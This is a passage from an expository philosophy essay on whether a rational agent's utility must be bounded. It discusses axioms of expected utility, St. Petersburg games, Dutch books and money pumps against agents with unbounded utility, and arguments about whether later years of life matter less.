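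The same proof works for any utility function that is unbounded above, because we can choose prizes whose utilities are at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. If utility is unbounded below, a game with ever worse outcomes leads to the same kind of contradiction, with the preferences reversed. The proof fails at its first step for the agent with v(n) = n/(n + 1), because she prefers four certain years to the game.

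The proof uses P7 twice, once to show that the full game is at least as good as each shortened one and once to compare the original game with the improved one. P2 and P3 are not enough on their own, because they let us improve the prize for one toss at a time, and so for any finite number of tosses, but not for infinitely many at once.

The proof needs the unrestricted domain only to ensure that the agent ranks the original and improved games, since every other act it uses has finitely many outcomes. P6 guarantees that there are events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, even if nobody tosses a coin. Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, likewise traces the bound to the assumptions that the states divide into infinitely many events, none of which the agent treats as impossible, and that every function from states to outcomes is an act.

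### Extending the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms lead to a similar result when applied to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, but they are not enough by themselves. If an agent's preferences over such gambles satisfy all four axioms, each gamble has a finite utility, and the utility of a mixture of two gambles is the probability-weighted average of their utilities.

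Let V be the utility of the game for the agent with u(n) = n. Each of the first n tosses contributes 1 to V, because it offers 2^k years with probability 1/2^k. There is also a probability of 1/2^n that the first n tosses all land tails and she plays on for longer lives. If R is the utility of playing on, then

V = n + R/2^n, so R = 2^n · (V − n).

R is negative when n is greater than V. If V is 100, for example, then after 101 tails the utility of her position is −2^101, even though she is certain to get at least 2^102 years of life. She would therefore prefer immediate death if it has a utility of 0.

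This is absurd, but the four axioms allow it. They relate the utility of a mixture to the utilities of its parts only when there are finitely many parts, so they don't constrain how a gamble with infinitely many outcomes compares with those outcomes. To rule the absurdity out, we have to add an axiom like P7, under which if something is worse than each of a gamble's outcomes, the gamble cannot be worse than that thing. R can then never be negative, so no finite V is possible and utility must be bounded.

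### Russell and Isaacs's argument

If rationality did not require continuity, an agent might avoid this result by giving the game an infinite utility. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that this would not work. Their argument does not assume continuity, and it allows utilities that are not real numbers.

In their example, Lin values each dollar as much as the last and has ticket A for a St. Petersburg game, which pays $2, $4, $8 and so on. The ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. A stranger offers her $100 and ticket B, which is for a separate game of the same kind, in exchange for ticket A. The trip to make the exchange costs $50, but the deal still seems good to Lin, so she sets off. On the stranger's porch, she learns that ticket B has paid $16. The offer is now worth $116, which is less than ticket A is worth to her, so she refuses it and goes home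 with ticket A and $50 less.

She would have done the same whatever ticket B had paid, because she preferred a fresh play to any result. She had only three strategies: stay at home, go and exchange the tickets, or go and keep her own. Staying at home was certain to leave her better off than the strategy she ended up following.

Russell and Isaacs blame this on her violation of the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose we divide the possibilities into separate events, each with positive probability. There may be infinitely many, as long as we can number them. Under the principle, B is at least as good as A overall if it is at least as good given each event, and better overall if it is also better given at least one of them. With a finite number of events, the principle is essentially Savage's.

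Given any result of game A, Lin prefers ticket B. So if we divide the possibilities by the results of game A, the principle implies that ticket B is better. But given any result of game B, she prefers ticket A. If we instead divide the possibilities by the results of game B, the principle implies that ticket A is better, and she cannot prefer each ticket to the other.

When the probabilities are given, the principle becomes Countable Independence. Suppose that in two lists of gambles, X₁, X₂, … and Y₁, Y₂, …, each Y is at least as good as the corresponding X. Then a mixture of the Ys is at least as good as a mixture of the Xs with the same probabilities, and it is better if some Y with positive probability is better than its X.

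Countable Independence rules out any gamble that is better than every one of its possible outcomes. The St. Petersburg game is a mixture of its prizes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It is also a mixture of infinitely many copies of itself with the same probabilities, since a ticket that always leads to the same game is a ticket for that game. Each copy is better than the corresponding prize, so Countable Independence implies that the game is better than itself, which is impossible.

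Russell and Isaacs defend both principles by analogy with the finite case. One common argument for Savage's principle is that anyone who violates it can end up following a strategy certain to be worse than another available to her. A second is that free information should never make an agent expect to do worse, yet Lin would rather commit to the exchange than find out what ticket B pays before she decides. In a third, Lin has a friend who shares her beliefs and values and knows more than she does. If he cannot tell her what he knows but can tell her what to do, she should surely take his advice, yet she would prefer to ignore it.

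None of these arguments depends on the number of events being finite. Russell and Isaacs point out that before we look out of a window, there is no finite list of everything we might see. Some philosophers reject the first argument because they think rationality governs choices at a single time, not strategies over several times. But this objection would undermine the argument for Savage's own principle just as much.

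### Infinite value without unbounded value

An agent can satisfy Countable Independence without having bounded utilities in the usual sense. Russell and Isaacs imagine Maggie, for whom a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park. She prefers whichever gamble gives the greater chance of the aquarium, and compares the chances of the park only to break ties. Her preferences satisfy Countable Independence, but no real-valued utility function represents them.

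The axiom does require a condition that Russell and Isaacs call Limitedness. A gamble Y is at least twice as good as X, relative to some baseline, if an even chance of Y or the baseline is at least as good as X for certain. Under Limitedness, no infinite sequence of gambles has each at least twice as good as the one before. Maggie's preferences satisfy this condition because any such sequence soon reaches a gamble so good that, for her, nothing is at least twice as good.

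Russell and Isaacs show that, for complete and transitive preferences, Countable Independence is equivalent to Limitedness together with ordinary independence. It is also equivalent to having utilities that are sequences of numbers between −1 and 1. The agent compares the expected values of the first numbers in the sequences, then those of the second numbers if the first are tied, and so on.

This allows for someone who would not risk a year of life for any sum of money. Her first number could be n/(n + 1), where n is her years of life, and her second m/(m + 1,000,000), where m is her money. She would violate continuity but satisfy Countable Independence, and she would always want more of both goods.

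It does not accommodate someone who accepts the risk premise. For her, 69 exchanges, each at a 1 percent risk, lead to a life more than twice as good as the original, relative to death, and every further 69 more than double the value again, without end. She violates Limitedness even if some of these lives are infinitely better than others.

### A contradiction without a utility function

A post on the internet forum LessWrong, *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction from even weaker assumptions. It shows that no preference relation over gambles can satisfy all three of these conditions:

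- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline and an infinite sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before relative to the baseline.
- Dominance: if she prefers each of the gambles B₁, B₂, … to the corresponding one of A₁, A₂, …, she prefers a mixture of the Bs to a mixture of the As with the same probabilities.

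Despite its name, the second condition is stated only in terms of preferences. It holds if, for each outcome in the sequence, the agent prefers a fair coin toss between the baseline and the next outcome to getting that outcome for certain. The agent with u(n) = n satisfies it if the baseline is immediate death and the outcomes are 1, 3, 9, 27, and so on, years of life.

Suppose a gamble gives her immediate death with probability 1/2, 1 year of life with probability 1/4, 3 years with probability 1/8, and so on. We replace each outcome with a coin toss that she prefers to that outcome.

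| Outcome | Probability | Coin toss she prefers | Probability of each result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate death | 1/2 | Death or 1 year | 1/4 |
| 1 year | 1/4 | Death or 3 years | 1/8 |
| 3 years | 1/8 | Death or 9 years | 1/16 |
| 9 years | 1/16 | Death or 27 years | 1/32 |
| And so on | … | … | … |

By dominance, the new gamble is better. But its probability of 1 year is 1/4, its probability of 3 years is 1/8, and so on, as before. Its probability of death is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is 1/2. It is the same gamble, so she prefers the gamble to itself, which violates antisymmetry.

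The proof rearranges only probabilities, which are all positive and add up to 1, so their order doesn't affect the sum. One reader of the post objected that rearranging an infinite series is not safe unless the series converges. This is true of sums of utilities, but the proof never adds up utilities.

Because the proof does not assume a utility function, we cannot escape it by replacing the real numbers with a richer number system that includes infinite values. The proof also does not assume that the agent's preferences are complete or transitive. She cannot avoid the contradiction by having no preference between infinitely good gambles, because dominance requires her to have one. Beckstead and Thomas's argument about tickets for longer lives is very similar, as the post acknowledges, but it relies on transitivity.

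According to the post, the proof works with any fixed improvement from one outcome to the next, not just a doubling, so we can apply it directly to the risk premise. Let n₀ be a lifespan, n₁ a longer one for which the agent would accept a 1 percent risk of immediate death, n₂ a still longer one for which she would accept that risk again, and so on. We can then construct a gamble that gives her death with probability 1 percent, n₀ with probability 0.99 percent, n₁ with probability 0.9801 percent, and so on, where each probability is 99 percent of the one before.

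She would rather have a 99 percent chance of n₀ than certain death, and a 99 percent chance of the next lifespan in the sequence than the current one for certain. If we replace every outcome of the gamble with the chance she prefers to it, each replacement carries a 1 percent risk of death, so the overall probability of death is 1 percent. The probability of n₀ is 99 percent of 1 percent, the probability of n₁ is 99 percent of 0.99 percent, and so on. These are the probabilities we started with, so dominance would rank the gamble above itself. Anyone who accepts the risk premise must therefore reject dominance or refuse to rank this gamble.

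### Weaker versions of dominance

She might reject dominance by treating all infinitely good gambles as equally good, so that improving every prize would make no difference to her. We can allow for this by weakening dominance to require only that if each B is at least as good as the corresponding A, then the mixture of the Bs is at least as good as the mixture of the As.

Her preferences still contradict each other if she also thinks that a chance of something better than death, with death otherwise, is worse than getting it for certain. Suppose she has played the St. Petersburg game for years of life and knows her prize. Whatever it is, she would rather toss a coin between playing again and dying, since even a 50% chance of playing is worth more to her than any finite lifespan. The weak version of dominance therefore makes a 50% chance of playing at least as good as playing for certain.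 By the same argument, she would have to be indifferent between playing for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of playing, with death otherwise.

The problem gets worse if outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. Suppose an agent's possible outcomes have utilities of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, and a gamble gives them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we group the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, the groups contribute

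(1/2 − 3/4) + (9/8 − 27/16) + …,

and every bracket is negative. If we leave the first outcome by itself and group the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, they contribute

1/2 + (−3/4 + 9/8) + (−27/16 + 81/32) + …,

and every term is positive. The first grouping presents the gamble as a mixture of gambles that are all worse than an outcome of utility 0, and the second as a mixture of gambles that are all better. To avoid ranking it both above and below that outcome, she has to deny that a mixture of gambles that are all better than some outcome must itself be better. The numbers only make the example easier to follow, since the post again states the proof in terms of preferences.

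### Restricting the infinite gambles

All of these results require the agent to rank gambles with infinitely many outcomes, however fast their prizes grow. One reply is to start with finite gambles and admit infinite ones only when finite gambles approximate them well enough. Mathematicians treat infinite series this way. The series 1 + 2 + 4 + … has no finite sum, but they do not conclude from this that numbers must be bounded.

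Wakker proves a version of Savage's theorem along these lines. Wakker thinks that the main fault in Savage's axioms is the demand for a complete ranking of all acts, and relaxes only this demand. The agent still ranks every act with finitely many outcomes, but she may leave out some of the others. Two further conditions govern those that she does rank:

- Step equivalence: each act is exactly as good as some act with finitely many outcomes.
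- Truncation-continuity: if she prefers an act to one with finitely many outcomes, she still prefers it when we cap its best outcomes, provided that the cap is high enough. A similar rule covers the worst outcomes.

Under these conditions, she maximizes expected utility, and her utility can be unbounded. A game that gives her k years if a coin first lands heads on toss k has no longest prize, but its expected value is two years. If u(n) = n, the game is as good to her as two certain years. Capping the prizes at ten years lowers its expected value only to 1.998 years. A game that gives her 2^k years fails the first condition, because she would prefer it to any shortened version and no act with finitely many outcomes could match it.

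Truncation-continuity has a separate purpose, which is to stop an agent from valuing an act at more than its expected utility. Cassese's theory, which also covers fewer acts than Savage's, allows this. Cassese calls the excess a bubble, and it is zero for any act whose utilities are bounded. For instance, an agent might value the game that pays k years at three years, although every capped version is worth less than two. Truncation-continuity excludes this, because an agent who prefers the game to two and a half years must also prefer some capped version to two and a half years.

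*An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* had earlier allowed unbounded utility in a theory like Savage's, also by dropping the requirement that acts be completely ranked. According to Wakker, it leaves several problems open, including how to handle utility that is unbounded both above and below.

A more permissive repair would allow the St. Petersburg game and give it infinite utility. But adding a year to every prize would then not make the game any better, which violates the sure-thing principle. Wakker suggests that comparing such gambles by the expected difference between their payouts may be more promising. The game with the extra year is then better by exactly one year. But this method can't compare Lin's two tickets, because the difference between their payouts has no expected value.

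### Requirements or conveniences

The axioms that rule out unbounded utility combine rules about how an agent ranks a gamble relative to its possible results with an assumption about which gambles the agent ranks. The rules look like requirements of rationality, since it is hard to see what could justify ranking a game that guarantees at least 2^102 years of life below immediate death.

The assumption about the domain looks more like a convenience. Savage included every function from states to outcomes, even those nobody could carry out, and did not know that this would limit how good outcomes could be. Cassese finds it hardly plausible that a ranking would be complete when there are infinitely many states, and quotes Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom. We could drop the domain assumption without having to accept as rational any particular choice that had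 seemed irrational before.

But an agent who refuses to rank the St. Petersburg game leaves easy comparisons unmade. If her utility for n years of life is u(n) = n, she prefers a St. Petersburg game cut off after enough tosses to ten certain years. The full game gives her at least as many years as the shortened one whatever happens, so it should be easy to rank above ten years too. If she ranks it above every finite lifespan, however, she violates the Countable Sure Thing Principle, because she will prefer a fresh play to any result of the game.

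She may not be able to keep such gambles out of her deliberations, either. *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* argues, much as Hájek did against Jeffrey, that a realistic agent who thinks unbounded utilities are possible should give a positive probability to encountering a St. Petersburg game. Some readers of the post replied that extremely good outcomes might be improbable enough to keep expected utilities finite, as in Jeffrey's theory. But this leaves open what she should prefer if she comes to believe otherwise.

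The analogy with finite gambles is therefore the best reason to treat the axioms as requirements. Someone who accepts Savage's sure-thing principle because it prevents regret needs to explain why she tolerates regret in infinite cases. She can reply that, under the usual axioms, no finite gamble is better than all of its possible results. If an infinite gamble is better than all of its possible results, she will be disappointed however it turns out, so perhaps we should not expect the principle to hold for it. This explanation has some force, but it exempts exactly the gambles that cause trouble for her.

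Russell and Isaacs are undecided. They find Methuselah's willingness to pay a dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough life perfectly reasonable, although it leads to a gamble better than all of its outcomes. They conclude that it is reasonable to be suspicious of their own principles.

The risk premise concerns only gambles with two outcomes, and an agent who accepts it can rank all finite gambles without contradiction. The axioms show that she cannot extend those preferences to every infinite gamble and still follow dominance, but they don't show that any of the preferences is irrational by itself. If rationality requires her to be able to extend them this way, she must give up the risk premise. She can still want a longer life, because an agent with v(n) = n/(n + 1) always prefers more years and can satisfy every axiom in this section. Under that requirement, a rational agent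 who always wants more must have bounded utility, at least if her preferences are also continuous.

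## Whether an agent with unbounded utility can be led to certain loss

An agent with unbounded utility might mind violating dominance because it can cost her money. Lin, for example, sets out to swap one St. Petersburg ticket for another and is certain to come home $50 poorer. Critics of unbounded utility have looked for more direct ways to exploit such an agent. Their main tool is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to an agent but together guarantee her a loss.

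In the usual kind of example, the agent loses money because of a fault in her probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general form. Suppose she thinks a card has a 25 percent chance of being a heart and a 25 percent chance of being a diamond, but only a 40 percent chance of being either. She will pay 25 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the card is a heart, and 25 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is a diamond. She will also sell, for 40 cents, a ticket worth $1 if it is either. The payouts cancel whatever the card is, so she loses 10 cents.

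### McGee's bets

In *An Airtight Dutch Book* (1999), Vann McGee constructed a Dutch book against an agent whose probabilities are coherent but whose utility is unbounded. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* gives the stakes in pounds, but we can put them in years of life and offer the bets to the agent with u(n) = n. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails.

- Bet 1: she gains 3 years if tails comes on the first toss, and otherwise loses 1.
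- Bet 2: she loses 4 years if tails first comes on toss 1, and gains 12 if it first comes on toss 2.
- Bet 3: she loses 12 years if tails first comes on toss 2, and gains 32 if it first comes on toss 3.
- Bet 4: she loses 32 years if tails first comes on toss 3, and gains 80 if it first comes on toss 4.

The series of bets never ends. From the second bet on, she loses n · 2^(n−1) years on bet n if tails first comes up on toss n − 1, and gains (n + 1) · 2^n years if it first comes up on toss n. In all other cases the bet is called off.

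Each bet has an expected gain of exactly one year: 3/2 − 1/2 for bet 1, 12/4 − 4/2 for bet 2, and 32/8 − 12/4 for bet 3. From bet 2 onward, the possible loss in bet n subtracts n years from her expectation and the possible gain adds n + 1. She therefore wants every bet, but the table shows the result of taking them all.

| | Tails first on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
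| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Bet 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +12 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −12 | +32 | 0 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −32 | +80 |
| Bet 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −80 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She loses any winnings from one bet on the next and always ends up one year short. Even if the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero, she loses a year on bet 1.

After any finite number k of bets, she has in effect traded one year for a 1/2^k chance of (k + 1) · 2^k years.

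| Bets she takes | Chance of the prize | Prize in years | Expected gain in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |
| The first two | 1/4 | 12 | 2 |
| The first three | 1/8 | 32 | 3 |
| The first ten | 1/1,024 | 11,264 | 10 |
| The first twenty | 1/1,048,576 | 22,020,096 | 20 |
| All | 0 | none | −1 |

With each new bet, she exchanges her prize for a larger one that she is half as likely to win. If she never stops exchanging, she ends up with no prize and has lost one year. Each bet raises her expected gain by one year, but her expected gain from the whole infinite series is −1 year. This is possible because the expectation of an infinite sum need not equal the sum of the expectations.

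### Why the book needs unbounded utility

A bookmaker can lead any agent whose utility is unbounded above to certain loss, because there is always a finite prize good enough to make up for halving the chance of winning.

If her utility is bounded, the bookmaker fails. Suppose she accepts a bet only if it raises her expected utility, given the bets she has already taken. If she accepted every bet, her expected utility would rise each time, so it would stay above the utility of not playing by at least the gain from the first bet. The first k bets and the whole series give different results only if the first k − 1 tosses all land heads. This becomes less probable as k grows, and because her utility is bounded, the results can't differ in utility by more than a fixed amount. The expected utility of the first k bets therefore approaches that of the whole series, so the whole series would also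 have to be better than not playing. But the whole series guarantees a loss, so she must refuse some bet.

For example, suppose the agent with v(n) = n/(n + 1) has ten years to live. Bet 1 raises her expected utility from 0.909 to 0.914. Adding bet 2 would lower it slightly, so she declines it. The bookmaker could tempt her further with larger prizes, but not forever.

### The Devil's wager

With McGee's Dutch book, the agent loses only one year, and only if she takes infinitely many bets. *The Ruin of Homo Oeconomicus* (van der Rijt 2006), a London School of Economics working paper, describes a game in which she can lose everything she has after finitely many rounds.

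Homo Oeconomicus, the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks, has a utility for wealth that is unbounded above, though each extra dollar adds less than the one before. We can set his utility of having nothing at 0. The Devil offers to multiply his wealth by 100 with a probability of 99.9 percent and to take all of it otherwise. If he accepts and wins, the Devil makes the offer again. Once he is so rich that a hundredfold increase is no longer worth the risk, the Devil raises the multiple until it is. If he always accepts, he has an even chance of being ruined within 693 rounds and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 rounds, and he will eventually lose everything with probability 1.

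Van der Rijt says that an agent has "demonic susceptibility" if there is some fixed probability of winning below 1 at which a large enough prize would always tempt him to stake everything. The main theorem is that Homo Oeconomicus is susceptible if and only if his utility is unbounded. Susceptibility is the risk premise with money in place of years and poverty in place of death, and the proof is essentially the same. Van der Rijt adds that someone who keeps taking a fixed risk is sure to lose in the end. If the Devil instead reduced the risk from round to round, ruin would no longer be guaranteed.

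Van der Rijt also claims that never stopping is the best plan. If Homo Oeconomicus plans to stop after t wins, his expected utility is the probability of t wins multiplied by the utility of his wealth at that point. This rises with t, and van der Rijt takes its limit to be the expected utility of never stopping. The Devil could choose the multiples to keep this limit just above the utility of Homo Oeconomicus's initial wealth, so Homo Oeconomicus would seem willing to accept certain ruin for almost no gain in expected utility.

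But someone who never stops ends up with nothing, with probability 1, so the expected utility of that plan is zero, not the limit. If Homo Oeconomicus had to choose a plan in advance, he would rank never stopping below every plan that stops. The argument therefore shows that he would end up ruined if he looked only one round ahead, not that he would choose ruin if he considered the whole game.

Bounded utility protects even someone who looks only one round ahead. Suppose a woman's utility for m dollars is m/(m + 1,000,000), and she starts with $1 million. She will accept the first two offers, since winning would take her to $100 million and then to $10 billion. With $10 billion, her utility is 0.9999, and no prize could make up for a 0.1 percent risk of losing everything. She has a 99.8 percent chance of leaving with $10 billion.

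In *The Surplus Process as a Fair Game*, Gerber proves a more general result about an insurance company that makes only decisions that leave the expected utility of its surplus unchanged. Under mild conditions, its probability of eventual ruin is less than 1 if and only if its utility is bounded above. The bound limits the risk of ruin because, if utility is scaled so that the bound is 1 and having nothing has utility 0, ruin means a gap of at least 1 between the company's utility and the bound. If each decision maintains or raises expected utility, this gap cannot grow on average, so the probability of ruin can't exceed the gap at the start. For example, if the utility of m dollars is 1 − exp(−m/1,000,000), a company that starts with a million dollars has at most a 36.8 percent chance of ever being ruined, and one that starts with five million has at most a 0.7 percent chance.

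Gerber takes this as an argument for bounded utility but adds that the argument is somewhat weaker because the expected time until ruin is infinite in many cases where ruin is certain. In the Devil's game, by contrast, the agent lasts only 1,000 rounds on average.

### Deciding all at once or in sequence

Arntzenius and colleagues, who introduced Methuselah, deny that an agent is irrational just because someone can exploit her in this way. They point out that infinitely many good decisions can together lead to disaster even when nothing depends on chance. In one of their examples, a bank gives a man ten numbered roubles at a time, on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered one he has. It does this infinitely many times within an hour, with ever shorter pauses. He gains nine roubles each time, but has none at the end of the hour, because he has burned each rouble at some point.

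In another example, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven for each day that he first spends in Hell. God repeats the offer after each day in Hell, and the man always accepts, so he never gets to Heaven. His mistake, according to Arntzenius and colleagues, is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. Homo Oeconomicus makes the same mistake. If refusing would end the game, and he foresees that he would accept every later offer, he should refuse now because accepting leads to certain ruin.

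Their main example is designed so that looking ahead doesn't help. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. She cares most about staying and next about eating as much apple as possible. Satan points out that she is better off taking piece 1, whatever else she takes. If she takes finitely many other pieces, she gets more apple and still stays. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway and might as well have the extra piece. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all.

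If Eve decides about all the pieces at once, Satan's argument is invalid. Her options are whole sets of pieces, and taking none is better than taking all. With finitely many choices, the best combination must include the better option from each choice. But Eve has no best combination, since she could improve any finite set by adding a piece. She should therefore choose some large finite number. The same applies to McGee's bets, where taking twenty is better than taking ten, taking none is better than taking all, and no set is best. Arntzenius and colleagues compare only sets with a well-defined expected value, which some infinite sets of the bets lack.

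If Eve decides about one piece at a time, what she should do depends on whether she can bind herself, that is, make a plan now that she cannot change later. If she can, she should commit to taking, say, the first million pieces and no more. If she can only form an intention to stop, the intention won't help, because after a million pieces she will have good reason to take another. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she is sure her present choice has no influence on her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece.

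To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he can help her only by recommending piece 37. None of the advisers makes a mistake, although together they get her expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues say the same of an agent who makes the decisions one after another. They reject any further rule of rationality that would condemn the whole sequence when each choice in it is right. On their view, she loses because she cannot bind herself.

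A Dutch book is evidence of irrationality only if someone who approves of each bet is committed to approving of the whole set. Arntzenius and colleagues deny that this commitment holds for infinite sets, because Eve approves of taking each piece without being committed to taking them all. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, are less sure that the ability to bind oneself solves such problems. Money pump arguments infer that an agent is irrational from the fact that it would make a series of losing trades. Bartha, Barker and Hájek conclude that if self-binding and similar solutions fail, the examples show that these arguments are invalid.

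### Whether bounded utility avoids the traps

Satan's argument works just as well if Eve's utility is bounded. Suppose staying in the Garden is worth 10 to her, the first piece of apple 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on, so that nothing is worth more than 11 to her. Yudkowsky gives another example in *Trust in Bayes*. If an agent's utility cannot exceed 1, someone can offer to exchange a payoff of 0.50 today for 0.75 tomorrow, then 0.75 for 0.875 the day after, and so on. If she always accepts, she never receives anything. Neel Krishnaswami replied in the comments that this trap fails if she discounts future payoffs and each delay has to come with some minimum payment, because her utility would eventually be too close to its bound for another such payment.

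These examples support Arntzenius and colleagues' claim that being exploitable in an infinite series of decisions does not make an agent irrational. But they don't show that agents with bounded and unbounded utilities are equally exploitable. Eve's outcome changes abruptly because God expels her for taking infinitely many pieces, and the man in Hell loses everything because he never collects his reward. McGee's game has no such rule, and the agent's winnings stop changing after a finite number of bets however the coin lands. Her loss depends entirely on how much she values very large prizes, and an agent with bounded utility avoids it without having to bind herself.

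Arntzenius and colleagues try to construct a version for bounded agents by dividing each of McGee's bets among many people, so that nobody can lose more than a dollar. Each person has a good bet, but the group is certain to lose a dollar. On later bets, the possible gain is barely more than twice the possible loss, and the loss is twice as probable, so a risk-averse person would refuse. Making each gain three times the loss easily fixes this. Arntzenius and colleagues infer that the puzzle has little to do with unbounded utility. But the group is not an agent with a bounded utility function, and none of its members is certain to lose. The earlier proof shows that a single person with bounded utility would refuse some of the bets if she were offered all of them.

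An agent with bounded utility can still be led to certain loss because of her probabilities. In another of their examples, God chooses one of infinitely many planets, and the archangel Gabriel assigns each the same infinitesimal probability. For each planet n, Satan offers him a bet that costs $2 if God chooses that planet and otherwise pays 1/2^n dollars. Gabriel accepts every bet, so he is certain to lose $2 on one and win less than $1 in total on the others.

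Gabriel violates countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of a numbered list of incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities, even if the list is infinite. Lopez-Wild cites a theorem by the statistician David Freedman, which says that if the running total of an agent's winnings has to stay within fixed limits, an infinite Dutch book against her exists only if her probabilities violate the ordinary laws of probability or countable additivity. Lopez-Wild argues that Gabriel's loss is a sign of irrationality because he could have avoided it by having better probabilities, whereas even someone with perfectly good probabilities can't avoid the loss in McGee's game.

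That is true if we hold her utilities fixed. But an agent with the same probabilities and bounded utility avoids the loss, so Lopez-Wild's test does not vindicate unbounded utility. A defender of unbounded utility has to say that an agent need not change what she values just to be safe from a bookmaker with infinitely many bets. That doesn't seem right to me as a general rule for all preferences, but the infinite cases don't seem to me to refute it either.

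Someone who values each year of life as much as the last has reasons for doing so, and the mere possibility of such a bookmaker does not show that those reasons are wrong.

### When only finitely many bets are possible

Nobody can make infinitely many bets. Finitely many bets, each with a finite expected utility, cannot form a Dutch book against an agent who maximizes expected utility with coherent probabilities, whether or not her utility is bounded. If every bet raises her expected utility, given those she has already accepted, then her expected utility is higher after the last bet than before the first. The bets therefore cannot leave her worse off in every outcome.

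Two bets can be enough, however, if they have infinitely many possible outcomes. Arntzenius and colleagues adapt an example from Broome in which ticket A pays $1 with probability 1/8 and $2 with probability 7/32. Each further prize is twice the one before and three quarters as likely, so the expected payout is infinite. Ticket B pays $2 if A pays $1. Otherwise, it pays twice as much as A with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7.

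Suppose an agent values each dollar as much as the last. If ticket A pays $4, then ticket B is worth (3/7) · 8 + (4/7) · 2, or about $4.57, to her. Whatever A pays, B is worth more on average, so she will give up A and a cent to get B. But whatever B pays, A is worth more on average, so she will pay another cent to change back. She then has the ticket she started with and is two cents poorer.

Arntzenius and colleagues answer the objection that she should not compare tickets of infinite expected value at all by describing a version in which she never has to. She learns what A pays and can spend a cent to receive B's payout minus A's. She then forgets what A pays, learns what B pays, and can spend a cent to receive A's payout minus B's. Each offer has a finite, positive expected value when she considers it, but if she accepts both, she is certain to lose two cents. If she could bind herself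 beforehand, she would commit to refusing both.

An agent with bounded utility cannot be led to certain loss in this way. Both tickets offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they have the same expected utility. If that expected utility is finite, the gains and losses from swapping average to zero, so swapping cannot be an improvement for every amount A might pay. For example, if her utility for m dollars is m/(m + 1), she will swap A when it pays $1 and keep it when it pays anything more. These tickets also fail against an agent with logarithmic utility, but tickets whose prizes grow fast enough would succeed.

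The exploitation argument therefore works only with infinitely many bets or with gambles that have infinitely many outcomes. Without them, an agent with unbounded utility can still accept terrible odds. If she takes the first twenty of McGee's bets, she will almost certainly lose a year, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 22 million years. But the bookmaker is no longer certain to profit, because she might win the 22 million years from him.

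## What speaks for and against having bounded utilities

An agent with bounded utility is safe from McGee's bookmaker, but she needs a reason unrelated to betting to think that her ten-thousandth year matters less than her first.

### Whether more years and more money matter less

Such reasons are easiest to find for money. If her lifespan is fixed, money can only improve the years she has, and there may be a limit to how good a year can be. A reader of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an online post in defense of bounded utility functions, suggests that within a finite time a person would reach a point where she feels pleasure constantly or has every preference satisfied. An agent who always wants more money could approach this point without reaching it. Her utility for n years and m dollars might be

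u(n, m) = n · [1 + m/(m + 1,000,000)],

so that money can almost double the value of each year but never quite doubles it. For any given lifespan, her utility for money is bounded. But her utility for years is not, so a limit on how good a year can be does not limit how good a life can be. For that, later years have to add less than earlier ones.

Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that anyone who lived long enough would run out of reasons to go on living. Greene (2017) sets out and disputes his argument in *Value in Very Long Lives*. Williams's example is Elina Makropulos, who in a play by Karel Čapek is 342 years old and bored with life. According to Williams, a person survives only as long as she keeps her character, and only a finite range of experiences suits any one character. If she lives long enough, she will have had them all and will have no desires left that give her a reason to continue.

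If an agent eventually has no reason to go on living, she no longer prefers a longer life, so this can't explain how an agent who always wants more could have bounded utilities. But her reasons could weaken without ever running out. Suppose she needs 1,000 years to go through every experience that suits her, and each time she repeats them, they are worth half as much to her as the time before. She will always want another round, but however many she lives through, their total value will be less than twice that of the first.

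An agent can become more and more bored and still have unbounded utility, if the value of each new round falls slowly enough. If the second round is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, the fourth a quarter as much, and so on, later rounds become almost worthless. But the total value of all the rounds passes ten times that of the first after 12,367 rounds, and eventually passes every finite number.

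Greene denies that boredom is inevitable. An experience seems repetitive only if we remember having had it before, and a meal at a favorite restaurant can be exciting if we have forgotten the last one. If memories fade quickly enough, even an infinite life need never seem repetitive. Greene adds that medicine can already relieve depression without turning the patient into someone else, so future medicine could presumably do the same for boredom. Thomas Nagel could not imagine becoming bored with life and wondered whether Williams was more easily bored than he was. Adrian Moore suggested that whether we agree with Nagel or Williams depends more on temperament than on evidence.

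Greene's argument removes one reason to value later years less, but it doesn't show that an agent must value them equally. If she cares only about how her life feels while she is living it, a forgotten round is as good as a new one. But she may also care about what her life as a whole contains and think that the fortieth round adds very little, even if it feels fresh, and neither attitude seems irrational.

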